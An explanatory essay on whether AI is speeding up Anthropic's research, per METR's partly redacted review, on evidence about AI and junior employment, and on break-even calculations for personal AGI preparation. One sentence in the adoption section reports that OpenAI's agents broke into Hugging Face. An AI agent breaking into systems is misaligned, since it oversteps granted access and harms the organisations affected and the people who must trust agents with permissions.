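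Anthropic has very probably sped up, since even the lowest of these estimates is above 1. A factor of 2 is a reasonable central guess, but better data could plausibly lower it to 1.4.

### What Anthropic held back

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before METR published it. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it admits that the public must now rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

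Even an honest reviewer adds little to a company's word if they see only the charts the company picks. METR could add more because it chose what to ask for, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in only a small number of cases. METR is also reasonably independent. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. METR needs the companies' goodwill to get access again, but it has criticised Anthropic before. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low and found that it did not adequately support that conclusion.

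METR also found that Anthropic had told the public too little about how fast it was moving. In a public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

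Anthropic did not round 1.97 up to 2, as a company seeking hype presumably would have. But it had a reason to stay below 2, because its own safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold. Its August wording may therefore reflect caution about the evidence, or reluctance to admit that it had reached the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the day METR published. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details about what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish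 a report with its own analysis in the coming weeks.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

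METR's report came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and news of faster progress may well have pleased buyers. McCandlish says the work with METR began earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating. The timing is a good reason to want the missing evidence, but it doesn't explain why METR's staff, who had no shares to sell, reached the same view as Anthropic.

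Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, is still trying to get that evidence. He asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined. On 4 December, Byrne (2026) asked again, requesting a confidential copy by 11 December. His proposal would address both of McCandlish's objections, because a committee reading the report in private would reveal nothing to Anthropic's competitors.

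### Why staff estimates prove little

The most dramatic figure in METR's report comes from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack. Employees using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

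METR had already shown how badly programmers can misjudge AI's help. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), it recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether AI could be used for each task, so the programmers could not choose to use it only on the easy ones or only on the hard ones. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and versions of Claude that are long out of date.

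In one study, 16 programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut that time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI. They got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had done the work themselves. The group was too small to give a precise estimate of the slowdown, and the programmers knew their code so well that AI would help them less than it would help a newcomer.

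METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which it considers too low because the programmers who gained most from AI tended not to take part. According to Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR concluded in February 2026 that programmers were probably getting a larger speed-up than in early 2025, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. So the old result doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today, though people still quote it that way.

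Overestimation also can't explain the whole gap between 12 and 2. The programmers in the trial thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed (1/0.8) but were working at 0.84 times (1/1.19), so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimate by the same factor, their true gain is still about eightfold.

Bottlenecks probably explain more of it. Suppose AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at 80% of her work but doesn't help with the other 20%, such as meetings and deciding what to try. Work that used to take ten hours now takes about 2 hours 40 minutes, so she is 3.75 times as fast overall. If half of a project's time was spent waiting for experiments before AI, and that wait hasn't shortened, the project finishes only about 1.6 times as fast. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how an employee could truthfully report a twelvefold gain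 on most of her tasks at a company that had not even doubled its pace.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter way to interpret such claims and applies it to an earlier survey in which staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. If the gain were real, Anthropic should be equally happy to keep its AI or trade it for technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that kind very unlikely.

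### Can the speed-up feed on itself?

The main reason for people outside the industry to care whether Anthropic's pace has doubled is recursive self-improvement, which could keep accelerating progress until people contribute very little to it.

Progress speeds up only if AI increases the pace of research by more than the problems get harder. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation lets researchers work 25% faster. If the problems stay equally hard, the next generations take 9.6 months, then 7.7, then 6.1. If each generation is also 25% harder to build than the last, every one takes 12 months. If each is 40% harder, the second takes 13.4 months and the third 15, so progress slows even though AI helps more with each generation.

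METR saw no evidence of major limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, and no sign of strongly diminishing returns. It concluded there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it is not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of those limits, which makes it one of the hardest parts of the report for outsiders to check, though it matters most for the future.

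According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on how much research Claude leads and found that full automation was plausibly close by the end of 2027. This projection assumes that the last tasks will be automated as quickly as the first. They may take much longer if they are choosing which experiments are worth running and noticing when a result is wrong.

### Does real work tell a different story?

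The best evidence against the fast forecasts also comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks their staff give it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for vague requests and faulty tools. Estimates of these task lengths based on test scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

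Some of this gap comes from differences in whose time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and by Naam's own account a specialist in that field might be up to ten times as fast. That could reduce a 33-fold gap to about 3.3-fold, which AI would close in roughly six months if horizons grew tenfold a year. Naam is right that the rest of the gap is real, and messy work seems the most likely reason for it.

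His stronger point is that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. Four months is a short period, though, and staff may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the AI, which would hold down its success rate even as it improved. If growth is still this slow a year from now, the forecasts of superhuman researchers in 2027 will be very hard to defend.

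Naam also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. He thinks much of it was Anthropic catching up with competitors, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. The 80% share is therefore much less certain than the finding that Anthropic sped up.

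Yet Naam and METR can both be mostly right, because they measure different things. An AI that can be trusted to work alone for only 16 minutes can still double a company's pace if its researchers split their work into short pieces and check each one. Such an AI would help researchers a lot without being able to replace them well, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR.

### How much of the hype charge survives?

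METR, an outside group that takes no payment from the AI companies, has seen internal data and largely agrees that AI is speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic. Until November, a sceptic could fairly say that only the companies selling AI claimed this. METR also found Anthropic's August statement too modest, which counts against the suspicion that the company invented the acceleration to sell shares.

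This also gives people who aren't selling AI a better reason to urge preparation. Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, said in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) that now is the time to prepare for recursive self-improvement.

But METR measured Anthropic's speed, and nobody has measured how much work remains before AGI. If AGI was six years away at the old pace, doubling the pace would bring it to three, but if it was 40 years away, it would still be 20 years away. Critics can therefore accept every number in METR's report and still doubt Amodei's date if they think that a lot of work remains or that the hardest part is the messy work METR's index leaves out.

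## Is AI already changing jobs as the warnings say?

Dario Amodei forecast that AI could push unemployment to 10–20%, but so far it has stayed well below that. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the US unemployment rate was 4.2%, and that the rate for recent college graduates was 5.6%, about the same as a year before. But Amodei was warning mainly about entry-level office jobs. People in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce, so unemployment among them could rise sharply before the national rate moved much.

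### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of such trouble comes from a Stanford paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of American employers, with a total of 3.5 to 5 million full-time staff, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, then compares workers of the same age in highly exposed jobs, such as customer service and software development, with those in less exposed ones.

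Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

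About half of the one-fifth gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. That growth made up for most of the loss in the exposed ones, so total employment at this age fell by only 1.9%. Employment in the exposed occupations fell because firms now hire fewer young workers into them. Since 2022, young workers in these occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by as much as young workers elsewhere. Even if AI caused all of the 11% fall in exposed occupations over three and a half years, that is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs.

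One finding does point to AI in particular. Using Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' employment fell where people commonly have Claude do tasks for them. They find no such pattern where people commonly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. There is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would produce that difference. Still, the tasks people hand over completely are probably the routine ones, and employers were automating and outsourcing routine work long before ChatGPT.

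### Is it AI, or something that came with it?

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides their exposure to AI. For example, their workers are more likely to have degrees and to be able to work from home. The next table adjusts for some of these differences and compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth. The ranges are calculated from the standard errors that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report.

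| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, remote work explains a little, and education explains half. After adjusting for all three, the true gap could be zero.

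It is hard to know whether to adjust for education. AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge colleges teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect. But if disrupted schooling during the pandemic left graduates badly prepared, an estimate without the adjustment wrongly includes that damage in AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

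The size of the gap also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in ADP's data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the national gap may be much smaller than the headline figure.

Government employment records do show a decline. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within states and finds that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in those most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. But it also finds that hiring dropped immediately, when AI can hardly have replaced many junior workers because so few firms were using it. Employ America notes that even in September 2023, ten months after the release, only 3.7% of American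 firms said they used AI.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. They study 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they consider AI exposure alone, it predicts a fall in junior hiring. When they consider it together with remote work, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often too small to measure. A plausible reason is that juniors are harder to train remotely, so firms whose staff work from home prefer people who already know the job.

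The timing also fits remote work better than AI. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. In a study reported by Temple University (2026), its economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earn less in occupations suited to remote work, but found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

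Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, find a gap among young workers even in jobs that can't be done from home. When they repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation as closely as they could on ADP payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come largely from the data, since Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls. Neither study can cleanly separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, because the jobs that people can do on a laptop at home are mostly the ones AI can help with.

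Both causes may have contributed, one after the other. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the pandemic broke junior office jobs into routine, machine-readable tasks, which would have made it easier for firms to give those tasks to AI later. This is only a reasonable guess at present, but it would explain why the decline began before ChatGPT and has continued.

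### Why unemployment tells a calmer story

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates relative to others. This finding and the Stanford result can both be true. If a graduate who wanted to be an analyst works in a café instead, there is one fewer young person in an exposed job, but unemployment doesn't rise because she still counts as employed.

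*The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites New York Fed figures showing that 42% of recent graduates work in jobs that don't usually need a degree. That share has been around 40% for decades. The same source reports that in spring 2026 employers planned to hire 5.6% more graduates from that year's class than from the previous one, after planning a small cut the autumn before.

EPI's *Class of 2026* makes a different argument against blaming AI. Unemployment has risen over the last three years among young people without degrees as well as among young graduates, who are much more likely to work in exposed occupations. This is some evidence that the job market is weak for beginners in general. But it doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because people without degrees also work in exposed jobs, such as those in call centres and offices. In the ADP data, the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs is clearer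 in occupations where few workers have degrees. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) likewise finds that in exposed occupations the number of workers without degrees fell while the number of graduates rose.

### What German managers expect

The evidence from other countries is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a Danish study that found no clear link between AI and total employment, and a British one that found that firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff. Rost and Stephany cite research on 110 economies in which job advertisements for exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release, but no more for junior posts than for senior ones.

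Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026. As an experiment within the survey, they asked every manager to imagine a lasting need for more entry-level work. Some managers, chosen at random, read that the work was standardised, while the others read that it needed judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring someone.

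Each manager was randomly assigned a description, so the difference must come from the descriptions. Managers consider what a junior would be doing, rather than regarding a job as replaceable just because a junior does it. A beginner who mostly fills in standard forms is therefore more at risk of being replaced than one who deals with unusual cases. The experiment can't show what these managers would do with a real vacancy, when wages and the quality of the applicants would also matter.

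On average, the managers expected AI to make them hire fewer beginners over the next two years and, to a smaller extent, fewer experienced people. Rost and Stephany had wrongly predicted that firms would want more experienced staff to supervise the AI. But most managers expected no effect, and the survey didn't measure how many jobs the others expected to add or cut.

### More code, but how much more output?

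AI can save people a lot of time without changing how many of them a firm needs. In June 2025, the technology chief of a customer-support software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers through company records, which are more reliable than asking programmers how much faster they feel. The study counted pull requests, which are batches of code changes that a programmer submits for checking.

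The average developer submitted 21 pull requests a month before the order and 44 by April 2026. Other things also changed in those months, so He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers whose use of AI had not changed at the same time. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods found average gains of only 14% and 18% after a developer started using AI, and neither result was statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate the gain because it grows with practice.

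With more code to check, each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests, and the company increasingly let AI review AI-written code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and people approved more of them without comment. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, so quality probably didn't collapse, but that figure wouldn't include problems that take years to appear. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

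By then the company was using AI to produce more software with more people. AI was writing about 90% of its pull requests, the kind of figure people often quote as a sign that programmers are finished. But the total number of pull requests had risen 3.1-fold while the number per developer had roughly doubled, so about one and a half times as many people were submitting code as before. Some of them may have been managers who had rarely written any, and one growing company can't represent its industry.

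More code also does not always lead to more software that people use. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Reported effects on profit have also lagged behind adoption. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it had little reason to understate the effect.

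The Census Bureau's survey of American firms is the best long series on AI adoption, but its question has changed. The Bureau first asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and later whether it used AI in any business function, which includes tasks like writing marketing emails. The rise from 3.7% in 2023 to the latest figures is therefore partly due to the new question. On the new wording alone, adoption rose from 18% to 22% of firms in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). That is steady growth, but nearly four in five firms still say they don't use AI at all.

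### Decades or years?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would expect this lag. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between what AI models can do, the products developers build with them, and how people and firms use those products. A model's abilities can improve in months. Building a diagnostic tool that a hospital can rely on takes longer, and it takes longer still for the hospital to adapt its routines, training and legal responsibilities to the tool. Because the later steps are slower, they expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, even if the models keep improving quickly.

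Electricity is their main precedent. Many factory owners at first just replaced the steam engine that drove all their machines with an electric motor, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Computers also spread slowly. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that job titles created during the 1980s accounted for only 3.8% of American work in 1990. Titles created during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% in 2000, 23 years after the first mass-market personal computers.

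But an AI agent, unlike an electric motor, can do some of the work of adapting a firm to use it. It can read the firm's manuals, write the code that connects it to the firm's database and test the connection. For similar reasons, Dwarkesh Patel thinks firms should find a capable AI easier to take on than a new employee. If agents become good enough to install themselves, the history of electricity may be a poor guide to AI adoption.

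The customer-support company's experience partly supports each side. The share of its pull requests written by AI rose from almost none to about 90% within roughly a year, far faster than any factory changed its motors. When checking the code became a bottleneck, the company used more AI to relieve it, much as predicted in the reply. But output took ten months to double, even with an order from the top and an unlimited budget. AI also raised output by 44% in newer parts of the code but by only 12% in parts that dated from before 2022, and the smaller gain could not be distinguished from zero. Firms with older software will therefore probably move more slowly.

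A person also has to give an agent permission to act. Someone at a bank must decide whether it may move customers' money, and has good reason to decide slowly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. So the 2026 data support Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy as a whole, though the reply already describes some software companies quite well. The reply could become right about other firms if agents get more reliable, but predicting that they will is again a forecast about capability.

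The speed of AI adoption matters a great deal to workers. In Esposito and Zhang's economic model, a sudden improvement in AI immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, paid hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years, as existing firms expand and new products create work. The model simplifies the real economy, and both Esposito and Zhang work at micro1, an AI company, which may make them more hopeful than most. But the model shows how people who agree about what AI will eventually do can disagree about whether it will put many people out of work, if they expect adoption to happen at different speeds.

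Esposito and Zhang also checked American data on jobs gained and lost up to the first quarter of 2026, and found no difference between industries more and less exposed to AI. Their model predicts this result if adoption is slow. They rightly add that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment.

### When a company blames AI

Some companies cite AI when they announce layoffs, and critics suspect it is an excuse. A firm that hired too many people during the pandemic, or is losing customers, would rather tell investors that it has become more efficient, and it usually doesn't have to prove the reason it gives.

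If AI layoffs were common, workers in occupations exposed to AI should be losing their jobs more often than others. The ADP records show no such difference among young workers, which is decent evidence that AI layoffs are still rare. But the records combine quits with dismissals, and fewer people quit when hiring is slow, so a drop in quits could hide a rise in layoffs. American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month, so even 100,000 AI layoffs in a year would be hard to see in the totals.

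Some narrower groups show signs of job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* finds that unemployment among graduates from more exposed occupations rose by about half a percentage point. Those counted as unemployed had lost or left jobs in these occupations, so the rise can't be due only to beginners who never found one.

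The German survey offers an unusual test of the excuse theory. Managers' answers varied a lot with how well business was going, even though Rost and Stephany asked only about AI's effect on hiring. Among firms whose revenue was falling and likely to keep falling, 41.9% expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with steadier or mixed revenue. The shares expecting a substantial cut were 15.5% and 5.6%, respectively.

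This pattern would appear if struggling firms blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. But the managers were answering a research institute's questionnaire, where they had much less reason to make excuses than in front of shareholders. Perhaps firms in trouble turn to AI sooner because they need to save money, in which case AI and weak sales both cause the cuts. The distinction still matters to the person who lost the job, because a job lost for lack of customers may come back when demand recovers.

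### What would move first?

Mass displacement has not happened. The worst effect the data support is a large fall in the number of young people starting certain jobs, and AI is probably one of several causes. But the payroll records end in June 2026, before Anthropic finished training the models that METR assessed in the autumn, so the records are a poor guide to the remaining years of Amodei's forecast.

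If the warnings come true, hiring should change before anything else. A firm that expects to need fewer people can leave a vacancy open, which is cheaper and less unpleasant than dismissing someone. This is why the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks workers by age and occupation as an early sign for the rest of the economy. That sign has already worsened, but it could get much worse without showing whether experienced workers will be affected next.

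People whom firms didn't hire at 23 in 2023 are 26 now, so the shortage will move up through the age groups even if AI never replaces an experienced worker. A growing gap among people in their late twenties therefore wouldn't show that AI is displacing experienced workers either. A better test is whether people over 30 are losing jobs at a rising rate in exposed occupations but not in others. If job losses rise in both, the most likely cause is a recession. If they rise only in exposed occupations and stay high for several quarters, the displacement that Amodei described will have begun, probably well before it shows up in the national unemployment rate.

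## Which personal preparations pay when the date is unknown?

A household can prepare sensibly for AI without deciding whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2050. It has to judge whether disruption is likely enough to justify a particular step. If the step is cheap, people whose forecasts differ by decades can often agree on whether to take it.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a step costs *C* and brings benefits worth *B* whether or not AI disrupts a worker's career. If disruption comes, she loses *L*, and the step saves a share *r* of that loss. With a probability of disruption *p*, she can expect the step to bring her *B* + *prL*. It pays when this is more than *C*, which means when

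*p* > (*C* − *B*)/(*rL*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of disruption above which the step is worth its cost.

Suppose an office worker values her time at $30 an hour and would lose $60,000 if AI took her job, through months without work and lower pay afterwards. Matt Shumer's hour of practice a day for six months would take about 180 hours, or $5,400 of her time, and a $20 monthly subscription would add $120. If the practice would save her 20% of the loss, or $12,000, but bring her nothing if AI didn't take her job, she would break even at a 46% chance of losing it to AI (5,520/12,000).

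A smaller step breaks even at a much lower probability. Ten hours and one month's subscription cost $320. If they prevent 5% of the loss, or $3,000, that probability is about 11%.

These numbers are illustrative, and comparing the two results directly is slightly misleading, because someone who has done the ten hours needs to know what the other 170 would add. Those hours cost another $5,200 and save another $9,000 if disruption happens, so their break-even probability is 58%. A worker who puts the chance of disruption at 50% should therefore stop after ten hours, even though the full six months would be better than nothing.

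Her decision depends on the chance that she loses this income while the practice still helps her, which may be much lower than the chance of AGI. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and that her chance of losing her job in that time is 40% if it arrives and 4% if it doesn't. Her overall chance of losing her job is then 22%. Even though she expects AGI far sooner than the expert panel does, only the ten hours are worth spending.

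*r* is the least certain number because nobody has measured how far practice with AI protects a worker from losing her job. If ten hours of practice save only 1% of her loss, the break-even probability rises from 11% to 53%. If her employer closes the whole department, the practice may save her nothing.

The rule also counts every dollar equally, but losing $60,000 hurts a family with no savings much more than a rich one. A family that might lose its home should prepare at a somewhat lower probability than the rule gives, just as people sensibly pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

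### When a step pays for itself

In the two examples, practice had no value unless disruption came, which is probably too pessimistic. If ten hours of practice save the worker half an hour a week, she gains about $65 a month, or $45 after paying for the subscription, and recovers her $320 in just over seven months. Over a year, *B* is larger than *C* and the break-even probability falls below zero, so the practice is a no-regret step, meaning it pays even if disruption never comes.

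If the longer course also saves her an hour a week for two years, *B* is $2,640 after subscriptions, and the break-even probability falls from 46% to 24%.

She should time herself instead of trusting her impression, because the programmers in METR's experiment misjudged their own speed. She also has to be able to use the time she saves. If her employer gives her more work for the same pay, most of *B* goes to the employer.

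Emergency savings are the best no-regret step for most people. A household that sets aside $6,000 still has the money, but gives up what it could have earned by investing it, perhaps $180 a year, or the interest it could have saved by paying off a loan. The savings can cover a broken car or a layoff, whether or not AI caused the layoff. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had enough set aside for three months of expenses, and fewer than half could cover a $2,000 bill from savings.

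The label "no-regret" is easy to overuse. When a reader asked Zvi Mowshowitz for no-regret steps in 2023, he replied in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that there were none "that you shouldn't have done anyway", and then suggested learning to code, whatever one expected from AI. Three years later, young people's employment has fallen in some jobs, including software development. Coding may still have been worth learning, but its value depended on a forecast about AI. Savings are safer because they can pay for whatever turns out to be necessary.

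### When is it better to wait?

A step can pass the break-even test and still be a mistake today, because it might be better to take it next year. Economists call the chance to decide later an option, and a person who acts now gives up its value.

Suppose a worker is considering a $30,000 course for a new occupation. The course will earn her $80,000 if AI disrupts her current occupation and nothing otherwise, and she puts the chance of disruption at 45%. The course is worth taking because her expected gain is 0.45 × $80,000 − $30,000, or $6,000.

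But suppose she will know in a year whether disruption is coming, and that starting late would cut the benefit by $10,000, to $70,000. If she waits, she pays for the course only if she needs it, so her expected gain is 0.45 × ($70,000 − $30,000), or $18,000. That is three times her expected gain from starting now.

In general, if delay costs *D* when disruption comes, acting now is better than waiting when

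*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

The left side is what she can expect to lose by being late, and the right side is what she can expect to waste by being early. In this example she should act now only if *p* is above 75%. If the courses were likely to fill up, and a year's delay therefore cost her $45,000, she should act at anything above 40%. Waiting is less valuable than this calculation implies, because a year of real evidence never settles the matter completely. For a cheap step, (1 − *p*)*C* is small, so she seldom has much reason to wait.

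Waiting is most useful if the next few years will be informative, and they probably will be. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argues in the Future of Life Institute podcast *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025) that AI improves mainly because companies keep adding computing power and researchers. He thinks they will struggle to keep up that pace sometime between 2028 and 2032, so an explosion in AI's abilities will probably either begin within about seven years or take much longer. He expects to know much more about which it will be within three years.

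People who wait need to decide in advance what would make them act, or they may explain away every warning. The newsletter post *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* recommends writing a plan now and deciding later whether to carry it out, because "preparation isn't execution". An accountant could test AI on ten of her own recent tasks every six months. She might decide to apply for a different kind of job if it does eight of them well enough for her to sign off on, or if her firm leaves two vacancies in a row on her team unfilled. Her trigger has to come early enough for her to act on it. If she needs eight months to retrain, a layoff notice is too late, but a hiring freeze may give her time.

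Firms face the same choice on a larger scale. The title of a 2026 paper on how they should adopt AI, *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, would also summarize the advice for households.

Sometimes, however, waiting is the irreversible choice. John-Clark Levin, who researches the path to superhuman AI, says in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* that people shouldn't rush to have children, because fertility medicine in the 2030s will make childbearing in one's forties about as routine as it is in one's thirties today. If he is wrong, a woman who waited on his advice can't regain her lost fertile years. Mowshowitz expects AI to be very dangerous but still tells readers to have children. Todd would consider a delay only for people who wouldn't much mind waiting five years even if AGI weren't a consideration. His advice is far safer because it doesn't depend on a medical breakthrough.

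### The advice, sorted

*How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024) is one of the best-known guides. Its steps include getting to know well-informed people, saving a lot, investing in what would profit from an AI boom, borrowing at long-term fixed rates, becoming a citizen of a country likely to control AI wealth, and finding a safe place to live outside the cities. The guide presents these steps as useful even if AGI isn't imminent. Some are, but others would be very expensive mistakes if it isn't.

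| Step | What it costs if no disruption comes | Can it be undone? | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months' expenses in savings | A slightly lower return | Yes | Now, at any probability |
| Ten hours with AI tools | About $320, often recovered | No, but the loss is small | Now, for most office workers |
| Friends and professional contacts | Some time | Little to undo | Now, at any probability |
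| A modest holding of AI shares | Possibly much of the money | Yes, perhaps at a loss | For people with exposed jobs who already have savings |
| Moving abroad for citizenship | Years away from home | With difficulty | For people who would like to move anyway |
| Leaving a degree | Part of a lifetime's earnings | With difficulty | At a high probability only |
| Ending retirement saving | A poor old age | Hardly at all | Almost never |

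Building relationships belongs near the top of the list. Todd recommends knowing someone who can say how good a new model really is, because asking them is quicker and more reliable than reading every announcement. Levin expects the jobs that resist automation longest to depend on being liked and trusted, and adds that relationships are central to life whatever happens to jobs. They are therefore worth building even if the forecast is wrong.

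AI shares are a form of insurance for people whose jobs are at risk. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues that investors pay high prices for these shares partly because they would gain value if AI displaced their owners. Suppose the office worker buys $5,000 of them. If they triple when AI takes her job, she gains $10,000 towards her $60,000 loss. If AI disappoints and they fall to $1,500, she loses $3,500 but keeps her salary. On these numbers, the purchase breaks even on average if AI has a 26% chance of taking her job. The paper stresses that this insurance is only partial. Ordinary investors can't buy some of the most important AI companies, and the insurance is worthless if everyone dies. AI could also take her job while competition ruins the companies' profits. An Anthropic employee who buys more Anthropic shares increases her risk, since she could lose her job and her savings together.

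Mowshowitz opposes borrowing, except for a mortgage. Todd's interest in fixed-rate debt makes some sense, because a loan taken at a low rate would become valuable if a boom pushed up interest rates. But someone who takes a loan due in 2033, expecting the economy to be transformed by then, may be unable to repay it if that doesn't happen, though with a mortgage she would at least have a house.

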